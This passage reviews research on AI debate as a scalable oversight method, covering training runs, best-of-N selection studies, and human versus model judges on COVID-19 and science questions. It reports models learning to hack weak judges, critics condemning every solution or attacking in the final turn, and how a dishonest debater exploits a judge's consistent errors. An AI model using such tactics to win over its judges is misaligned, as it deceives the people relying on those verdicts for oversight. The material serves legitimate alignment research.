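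The team also told some proposers to give wrong answers. These proposers followed the instruction at first, but about a fifth of the way through training they were solving the problems instead, and they reached nearly the same peak accuracy as the others. Solving the problem was evidently an easier way to win than defending a deliberately wrong answer. The team calls this a mild test, since a prompt is a much weaker source of dishonesty than a habit acquired in training.

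### Weaker judges and longer debates

In another experiment, the team weakened the judge by switching off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words, so that it could hardly solve problems itself. In one-player training, the model then quickly learned to hack the judge. Adding a critique slowed the decline in both MCC and the proposer's accuracy, and adding a rebuttal slowed it further. With the rebuttal, the model came close to the accuracy it had reached with the normal judge and a critique alone. A rebuttal made no difference with the normal judge.

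This is the clearest evidence so far that a reply can help a judge. It fits the idea that a weak judge gains most from further argument, but the arguments were poor. Critics facing the weakened judge often invented errors, and proposers answered with heavier emphasis and accusations of their own. A critic alone easily swayed the judge, which went back to looking at the mathematics only when it also had the rebuttal.

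### Critics and the length limit

In preliminary runs without a length limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the normal judge tended to favour longer text. The proposer's accuracy then collapsed. The team fixed this by penalising critiques and rebuttals longer than a set limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. Private reasoning had no such limit.

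The team thinks that, with current models, debate training will probably lead players to hack the judge by default unless developers restrict them. The team's positive result therefore comes from a game that the researchers had already adjusted until it was balanced. The 150-word limit may also leave too little room to explain a subtle error to a judge who needs the explanation.

Even within the limit, the critics became less candid. Early in training they often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end they rarely did. Training produced the same behaviour whether the prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions and raise only serious flaws or to make the strongest case against the solution. The critics pointed out real gaps in the reasoning but also quibbled over the wording of problems. These quibbles occasionally won a few of the judge's eight votes but rarely a majority.

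The DeepMind team also looked for the cycling that Irving and colleagues had feared in self-play, but saw no sign of it. The team played proposers from one stage of training against critics from slightly earlier and later stages. The proposers improved for about the first 40% of training and the critics for about the first 25%, with no clear gains after that.

### Accuracy that rises while the judge gets worse

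The DeepMind team contrasts its result with concurrent work by another group, which trained debaters on mathematics. That group also compared debate with one-player training and with verified rewards, using the open model Qwen3-30B as proposer and critic and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B as judge. The proposer's accuracy rose throughout training and, as hoped, finished between the two comparison runs. But the judge's verdicts became much less reliable after the first 50 steps, mostly because it rejected more and more correct solutions.

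The critics had learned to condemn every solution in strong language, whether or not they had found an error. In a longer version of the game, they first agreed with the proposer and then attacked in the final turn, when nobody could reply. Such attacks also persuaded a judge as large as the debaters, but more slowly.

The solutions kept improving under such a judge because the judge only has to favour correct solutions consistently, even if slightly. Suppose it accepts 10% of correct solutions and 4% of wrong ones. On equal numbers of each, it is right only 53% of the time, and its MCC is about 0.12. But a correct solution receives 2.5 times as much reward as a wrong one on average, so training still favours correct solutions. The danger is that the gap in acceptance rates will shrink or reverse as the critics improve.

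The DeepMind team attributes the difference mainly to the task. The other group's model had already mastered most of its easier problems, and its judge was already good at assessing solutions, so debate training could add little. That group then had to handicap its model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. DeepMind's model had more room to improve, and the team adjusted all of its weights.

The other group pointed instead to the rules of its game, which always reward the critic for persuading the judge that a solution is wrong and always give it the last word. Neither feature can be the whole explanation, because DeepMind's main version has both and its judge held up. The cap on critiques probably matters more. DeepMind's critics also took over when they had no cap, so both teams seem to have met the same problem, though only DeepMind's published runs included a remedy. But without a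 tight cap, accuracy collapsed in one case and rose in the other. The group that saw accuracy rise reported one random seed for each setting and had spent more effort on its debate prompts than on its one-player prompts. DeepMind gave no figures for its uncapped runs. Either result could change with more runs.

### Selection as a stand-in for training

Training runs are expensive, and they make it hard to tell whether the rules or the details of the training caused a result. In 2026, Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research group, replaced training with best-of-N selection. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique, at a cost of about $500. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged the results.

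They could then imitate players of any strength without generating more text. If a player draws n items at random from a pool of N, with replacement, and keeps the one the judge likes best, the item ranked k-th from the bottom comes out with probability

(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ

The proposer selects among solutions by value, which is the average judge score a solution gets against a critic of the chosen strength. With 50 solutions, a best-of-10 player picks the top one about 18% of the time, and a best-of-20 player about 33%. The ranking is reversed for the critic, whose goal is a low judge score.

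The main results cover 28 questions from three sources: programming problems, ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Without a critic, stronger selection raised accuracy by about 20 points on the puzzles but lowered it on the programming problems, even as the judge's approval rose. Adding a critic removed this judge hacking. A rebuttal improved results further on programming and puzzles but worsened them on the proofs. On programming and puzzles, debate also beat a proposer allowed to think longer, so the gain didn't come merely from generating more text. On the proofs, the extra thinking worked better.

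Gould and colleagues found almost no benefit from making the critic stronger. An ordinary prompted critic did about as well as one selected from ten attempts, within the margin of error. According to a follow-up comment under the post, averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques helped a lot, while choosing the most damaging critique added little, except on programming problems with a rebuttal. This suggests that the critic is useful mostly because it leads the judge to score the same solution several times.

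One of the published examples also shows how hard it is to tell a good critique from a lucky one. A program was meant to compute the average number of steps a random walk needs to visit every point of a star-shaped tree. For a centre with two neighbours, it returned 6. The weaker critique also calculated 6, so it had no counterexample, and the judge leaned towards accepting the program. The stronger critique calculated 4, and the judge rejected the program outright. That verdict was right, but it relied on a wrong number. The correct answer is 5, because the walk takes one step out and one step back, then needs three more on average to reach the other neighbour.

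The DeepMind team concluded instead that the critic must learn alongside the proposer, because in its preliminary runs debate with a frozen critic did no better than one-player training. Best-of-N selection may not reveal this need because it treats each question separately. It can find the most persuasive of 50 solutions to one problem but can't discover a way of fooling the judge that works on every problem, as the DeepMind proposers did when they trained alone. Gould and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also note that most of their tests used a judge that answered with a single word and debaters that didn't reason before writing, and that their solutions may have been under too little optimization pressure for a stronger critic to matter.

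### The honest side's advantage under pressure

Arnesen and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that honesty keeps its advantage in training. They assigned the sides, so their 4-point gain in judge accuracy is also a gain in the honest win rate. But their models were small, their judge could rely on genuine quotations, and Radhakrishnan had found no clear trend in a similar setting.

The 2026 runs have no assigned sides, and their results differ between the two roles. The proposer mostly scored better by being honest. With a capped critic, it kept giving correct solutions even after being instructed to give incorrect ones. This may hold only for problems the model can learn to solve. On other problems, any persuasive answer it gives will be wrong, and its score depends entirely on whether the critic finds the error and the judge believes the critic.

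The critic had no such advantage, though it did not lack the necessary knowledge. When the DeepMind team used reference answers to train a critic only to say whether a solution was right, it learned to do so reasonably well. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* had identified that ability as a condition for debate to help. But a critic rewarded for bringing the judge to the true verdict improved only slowly. The team suspects that the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent to learn from or too hard to change. Irving and colleagues' claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie assumes that the judge will recognise a good refutation, which this one often failed to do.

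Rules that are better in theory may not be enough either. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two models with the prover-estimator protocol, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues had designed to stop dishonest debaters from hiding errors in long arguments. They trained the estimator to give accurate probabilities and the prover to exploit its mistakes. The players settled into uninformative strategies or exploited the estimator's weaknesses. Guan and Hou conclude that training may not reach an equilibrium that favours honesty. Their models started from the 1-billion-weight Llama 3.2, so training may also have failed because the players were too weak to break a question about a story into useful parts.

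The judges in all of the 2026 experiments were models. The DeepMind judge came from the same family as the model it judged and had probably learned from similar data, so the two may share blind spots that a person and a far more capable system would not. People also have biases, and a critic trained against a human judge would presumably look for those instead. The DeepMind team replies that developers may well use each generation of models to judge the next, in which case a Flash Lite judge fairly represents future judges. This claim is narrower than the one Irving and colleagues made for debate with a human judge.

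## Human judges and model judges compared

Irving and colleagues expected models to do most of the judging, because training would involve far more debates than people have time to read. People would judge some of the debates, and a model would learn from those verdicts to predict what a person would decide and then judge the rest. The researchers thought this model could be weaker than the debaters and learn from less data, because judging a debate should be easier than taking part in one. They also suggested checking the model by showing it and a person the same debate and comparing their verdicts.

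Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned their model judge on human verdicts before training began, and Khan and colleagues had both people and models judge debates about stories hidden from the judges. Most other model judges have been prompted but not trained on human verdicts, so nobody knows how closely they resemble a human judge. The closest equivalent to the 2018 check is a set of agreement figures in a study of claims about COVID-19.

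### Judges with opposing beliefs about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested whether debate helps people who already have strong opinions. They screened 650 people and kept 68, half of whom accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and half of whom doubted it. These judges decided whether factual claims, such as ones about how well home-made masks work, were true or false. The 121 claims came from a collection that experts had checked against journal articles.

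OpenAI's GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and could cite reference sources. The judges gave an answer and a confidence rating, questioned the debaters or consultant over three rounds, and then answered again. This produced 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

| Judges | Debate: right before | Debate: right after | Consultancy: right before | Consultancy: right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
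| Accept the consensus | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Doubt the consensus | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. The improvements reported in the abstract, 15.2 points for the first group and 4.7 for the second, are the differences between final accuracy with debate and with consultancy. They differ because consultancy lowered the first group's accuracy and, for no obvious reason, raised the second's. The two groups were also almost equally accurate before hearing any argument, so a person's general view of the pandemic was a poor guide to how they would judge a particular claim. This makes the study a weaker test of belief bias than its recruitment suggests.

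Judges who accepted the consensus corrected a wrong answer in about 15% of sessions under both consultancy and debate. The difference between the protocols came entirely from judges abandoning a correct answer, which happened in 22.9% of consultancies and 8.6% of debates. The opponent in a debate therefore helped mainly by preventing this.

Judges in the consultancies showed belief bias. In Rahman and colleagues' breakdown of those sessions, judges sided with the consultant 84% of the time when it was right and 63% when it was wrong. When the consultant defended a wrong answer, judges who already held that answer kept it 81% of the time, and judges who had started with the right answer switched to the wrong one 51% of the time.

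Judges were also overconfident after consultancy. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a stated probability and the actual outcome, so lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, and the latter is worse than always saying 50%.

### More accurate without being more human

Rahman and colleagues then used models as judges. With debate, plain GPT-4o reached 69.8% accuracy and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, reached 70.7%, both close to the human judges' 70.1%. GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 77.3% when its prompt described one of the human participants, including their age, education, politics and views on COVID-19, and to 78.5% when the debaters were also given this description.

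Rahman and colleagues conclude that such judges could be more reliable supervisors than people. For the 2018 plan, what matters is whether they give the verdicts that people give. When the team re-ran the claims that people had judged, under the same protocol, GPT-4o agreed with the human verdict this often:

| Protocol | Without a persona | With a persona |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 52.2% | 64.7% |
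| Debate | 67.9% | 66.1% |

Two judges who are each right about 70% of the time would agree on about 58% of true-or-false claims if their errors were unrelated. Without the persona, the model and the human judges agreed on 67.9%, about 10 points more. The persona raised the model's accuracy by about 8 points, which by itself would raise the expected agreement to about 61%, but actual agreement fell to 66.1%. If anything, the persona made the model slightly worse at predicting what a person would decide after a debate.

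A predictor that disagrees with people on a third of verdicts falls short of the one Irving and colleagues described. However, two people who read the same debate will also sometimes disagree, which limits how well any predictor can perform. These models were also only prompted, and one trained on thousands of human verdicts might match people much better.

Agreement is a crude measure too, because a predictor can go wrong in more than one way. The forum post *Can we trust the judge?* proposes describing human judges in debate with signal detection theory, which separates how well someone tells two things apart from how readily they say yes. In this theory, a judge senses the strength of a case with some noise and accepts it above a cutoff. On the 84% and 63% acceptance rates from the consultancies, the sensitivity is about 0.67, where 0 means guessing, and the cutoff is low, so the judges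 accepted too often. With the same sensitivity and a neutral cutoff, they would have been right about 63% of the time instead of 60%. Their main problem was that they could barely tell good arguments from bad ones, so urging them to be more sceptical would have helped very little. A learned judge would have to reproduce both the sensitivity and the cutoff, since a debater can exploit either.

### People judging unfamiliar science

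In October 2026 Carro, Mester and colleagues reported a larger set of comparisons in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as laboratory nuclear fusion and molecules that are mirror images of natural ones, and wrote ten narrower questions about each. They wrote the true and false statements themselves and did not have specialists check them.

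Each person first chose between two general statements, one true and one false, such as that people have or have not built aircraft that fly reliably faster than sound. The team kept the numbers of people who chose the true and false statements roughly equal. Each person was then asked a narrower question, such as whether the United States in the 1970s banned supersonic passenger flights or only funded research into them and later lost interest. Someone who thinks such aircraft never existed will naturally prefer the second answer.

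Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 then debated the narrower question in three turns of up to 100 words each. There was no hidden text, so the debaters' only advantage was knowing more about the subject than a member of the public. Each of the 507 people in the final sample took part in one condition and saw one debate or consultancy.

In three of the conditions, people read a debate alone and gave a verdict on its question. Two of these groups later had a discussion, but the table shows their verdicts from before it. The numbers of people who changed their minds can be calculated from the published percentages.

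| Condition | People | Right before | Right after | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 18 | 16 |
| Debate only | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 4 | 19 |
| Debate, before discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 7 | 21 |
| Debate, before discussion with two models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 14 | 18 |

The second row shows the main result, a rise of 16.3 points (p = 0.028 after correcting for multiple tests). Consultancy produced no gain, although it raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, more than debate did.

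Recruiting equal numbers of true and false believers should start a group at about 50%, and the other groups did start there. The debate-only group started at 41.3% because its false believers answered only 20% of the narrower questions correctly, compared with 30 to 38% in the other groups. Part of its gain could come from this low start, which left more wrong answers to correct.

Looking separately at people who began right and people who began wrong allows for this. In the debate-only group, 35% of those who began wrong corrected themselves and 11% of those who began right were misled. In consultancy the figures were 41% and 44%. As with COVID-19, hearing one side corrected people about as often as hearing both, but misled them far more often. At the debate group's rates, a group that began 50% right would finish about 62% right.

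The other two groups had the same treatment up to this point, but they gained 11 and 4 points instead of 16. Across all three groups, the accuracy of the 324 people who read a debate alone rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, with 58 corrected and 25 misled. A gain of about 10 points is probably a better estimate than 16, and the difference between the numbers corrected and misled is unlikely to be due to chance.

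### Whether a corrected belief carries over

A fifth group of 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. For example, if a debate about supersonic flights convinced them that such aircraft existed, they should do better on a question about an accident in 2000 that involved one. The group was right 58.4% of the time, against 50.6% on the question they had answered at the start.

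Carro and colleagues take the 58.4% as a sign that the benefit transfers, since it is almost the same as the 57.6% in the debate-only group. But the interval around that difference runs from −15 to +13 points, so the data are compatible with either full transfer or very little. The 58.4% is also not significantly better than guessing. Nearly all of the rise came from people with the false general belief, who went from 31% to 48%, as one would expect if a debate can change that belief. Confirming this would require a larger group.

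### The same questions put to models

Carro and colleagues gave the full set of debates to eight models, which first answered each question unaided. These are the results for the five commercial judges and for the open model with the largest change:

| Judge | Unaided | After debate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
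| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

With debate, the top commercial judge, GPT-5.2, gained 11 correct verdicts, and the bottom one, Claude Sonnet 4, lost 12. One change falls just inside the usual threshold for significance and the other just outside it, but that small difference doesn't justify treating the first as a finding and the second as noise. Each judge read every debate twice, with the order of the speakers swapped, so either change could come from as few as six questions. Consultancy lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 84.4% to 76.6%, about as much as debate did.

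A debate can correct little when the judge model already knows the answers. The team therefore instructed the judges to hold either the true or the false general belief, which brought their starting accuracy close to 50%. Debate then mostly strengthened whatever belief Claude Sonnet 4 had been given. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with the false one. In consultancy, the model instead tended to follow the consultant, whatever it had been told to believe. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the model most open to correction, but its accuracy with the false belief rose only from 3.5% to 20.2%, compared with a rise from 20% to 44% for people with a false belief.

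These instructions probably do not produce anything like a human prior. The prompt told the model to answer faithfully from an assigned point of view but also to revise that view if the arguments were strong enough, so a judge that kept its view may have been following the first instruction. The instructed models' answers to the narrower questions also matched their general belief 87% of the time, compared with 67% for the human judges. A person who doubts that fusion works in the laboratory still gets many questions about fusion right, while a model told to doubt it gets nearly all of them wrong.

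### Gain and final accuracy

Rahman and colleagues found that models with personas judged better than people, while Carro and colleagues found that debate helps people but does not reliably help models. Much of this apparent disagreement goes away when judges' improvement is considered separately from their final performance.

In the 2026 experiment, debate improved human judges by more points than model judges, but people remained far less accurate. They reached 57.6% with debate, while the weakest of the five commercial model judges scored 79.0% even after debate had lowered its accuracy. GPT-5.2 without debate scored 27 points higher than people who had read one, so asking it directly would have been a better way to get verdicts on these hundred questions.

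Measuring improvement in percentage points also favours judges who start with lower accuracy. GPT-5.2's error rate fell from 15.2% before the debate to 9.6% after, a reduction of more than a third. The same relative reduction was 28% for people in the debate-only group and about 20% for all 324 people. By relative reduction in errors, the best model result is at least as good as the human one.

The questions in the 2026 experiment were hard for the people but mostly easy for the models, whose training data probably contained the answers. Debate is meant for a judge who does not know the answer, and only the human judges there were in that position. Khan and colleagues' model judges also did not know the answers, because they could not read the story, and they gained a great deal from debate. The difference between people and models in the 2026 experiment may therefore come mostly from what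 each already knew. Carro and colleagues offer a similar explanation. They also tentatively suggest that debate works best when the gap between judge and debater is neither very small nor very large, though they did not vary that gap directly.

The two studies support the claim that an opponent protects people from being misled. They used different subjects, debaters and recruits, and in both, people abandoned far fewer correct answers after a debate than after a consultancy. The size of the benefit is uncertain, because three groups given the same treatment gained 4, 11 and 16 points. The debate-only group's final accuracy was 57.6%, with a margin of about 10 points either way, a range that includes 50%. Its lead over consultancy, at 48.8%, could easily be chance. One model improved and others got worse on a hundred questions, which is not enough evidence to say which kinds of model debate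 helps.

The 2026 data would also allow a proper version of the 2018 check, because people and models judged debates from the same set. Comparing average accuracy cannot replace this check, since two judges can both be right 60% of the time and still disagree about most of the debates.

### What a fixed judge lacks

Models can read far more than volunteers can. Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 verdicts from models and 507 from people, after removing roughly a quarter of their human recruits, mainly for failing an attention check or finishing too fast. They limited each turn to 100 words so that readers would not lose concentration. Debates in the COVID-19 study took about 11 minutes each. Irving and colleagues had foreseen that people might lose track of a long debate even if every step was easy to check, and that judges who can hold only a few statements in mind at once might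 make more mistakes. Model judges do not tire in this way, so testing them reveals little about how long a debate people could follow.

People can also get better at judging. Irving and colleagues hoped that practice or teaching would reduce belief bias. A person who has fallen for a trick twice may recognise it the third time, whereas a fixed model will keep falling for it. Neither study can show how much people learn, since one gave each person a single debate and the other about nine.

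The most important difference between human and model judges is the kind of mistakes they make. If a tired person judges one debate in ten carelessly, the careless verdicts affect honest and dishonest debaters alike over thousands of debates, so they slow training without pushing it in a wrong direction. But if a feature of an argument always causes the same error, a debater can learn to produce that feature, as debaters trained against a fixed judge quickly did.

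Model judges have consistent biases. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) lists preferences for long answers, certain formatting and text by models of the judge's own family. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, accepting a wrong solution accounted for at least 70% of the judge's errors in 14 of 20 combinations of models and protocol. People also make consistent errors, including belief bias, but belief bias varies with what each person believes, so a debater facing many different people has no single error to learn to exploit.

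### Systematic errors and the case for juries

*Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) analyses repeatable judge errors in debates that split a question into ever smaller ones, such as the prime-counting debate. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, systematic errors can let a dishonest debater win, and a jury of different judges might reduce the risk.

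A small version of the prime-counting debate shows how little judge error a dishonest debater needs to win. There are 172 primes below 1,024, and the dishonest debater claims 173. The judge checks every number correctly except 91 (7 × 13), which it always calls prime. At each split, the dishonest side gives the true count for the half without 91 and one too many for the half that contains it. The honest side has to challenge the false count, so after ten splits the debate arrives at 91. The judge declares it prime, and the dishonest side wins every time with this strategy. A judge that errs at random on 1% of checks makes about ten times as many mistakes, but the dishonest side wins only one debate in a hundred, because it cannot predict which checks the judge will get wrong.

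Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how safe a judge is, since the dishonest side chooses where the debate ends. A jury helps if its members make different mistakes. Suppose three judges each consistently misjudge ten of the 1,024 numbers. A majority verdict is wrong only for a number that appears on at least two of the three lists. If the lists are unrelated, the chance that any such number exists is about one in four. If the three judges are copies of one model, the lists are identical and the dishonest side can still use all ten numbers.

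*SLMJury* (2026) gives an idea of how often models share their mistakes. It tested juries of three drawn from the five best judges in a comparison of small models, which had to say whether answers were correct. The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time. Three judges that good with unrelated errors would reach about 97% by majority vote. The ten possible juries scored between 88.8% and 89.6%. The explanation given is that the top judges make most of the same mistakes. For K judges with error rate ε and an average correlation ρ between their errors, the variance of the jury's error is proportional to

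ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K

If three judges' errors are uncorrelated, the variance of their average error is a third of that for a single judge. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the variance is 93% of that for a single judge, so the two extra judges reduce it very little.

### What voting and discussion did

Carro and colleagues tested majority voting, one of the remedies that Irving and colleagues had suggested for belief bias. They sorted 216 of their participants into 72 groups of three, and the members of each group had read the same debate. The majority vote was correct in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When votes were weighted by stated confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest final figure for people in the study. After the debate, the weighted vote was correct in 47 groups and the unweighted vote in 45, so there is little reason to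 prefer one method to the other.

Voting exaggerates the gain from debate in this situation. If each of three people is right with probability p and they err independently, the majority is right with probability 3p² − 2p³. When each person is right 45% of the time, the majority is right 42.5% of the time, and at 60% it is right 64.8% of the time. A 15-point improvement for individuals becomes a 22-point improvement for groups, though individuals learned the same amount from the debate either way. Voting does harm when individuals are usually wrong, because the majority is then wrong even more often. The accuracy of groups in which most members held the false general belief rose from 19.4% to 41.7%, so they were still wrong more often than not.

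Discussion did not significantly improve people's accuracy. Groups of two to four discussed the debate online for up to ten minutes, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2% while their confidence rose by about 5 points. When one person discussed the question with two models, each arguing for one of the answers, the person's accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which is not significant, and their confidence rose about as much as it did in the groups.

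The panels of models were closer to the situation that worries Voudouris and colleagues. Carro and colleagues built panels from copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some instructed to hold the true belief and some the false one. Majority voting did not improve accuracy significantly, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three. Making the judges discuss until they agreed lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, because a single judge with the false belief often led a correct majority to the wrong answer. In discussions without forced agreement, judges in the minority tended to give way to the majority, and they gave up right answers more often than wrong ones (25.8% against 17.7% in panels of three). Carro and colleagues suggest that this may challenge the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but the difference is not statistically significant after adjusting for how confident the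 judges were (p = 0.22).

Mixed panels of seven, drawn from five models, improved from 58.3% to 64.3% after discussion (p = 0.006). Their members also had different demographic personas, so it is unclear whether the variety of models or of personas helped. The team did not test majority voting in mixed panels.

None of these experiments tested a jury against debaters who search for claims that a majority would misjudge, which is the situation that makes a jury necessary. The debaters only argued the statements they were assigned. Debaters trained against a jury would presumably look for errors that most of its members share, and Voudouris and colleagues regard this worst case as the one that matters. The number of such errors for a mixed panel is still unknown.
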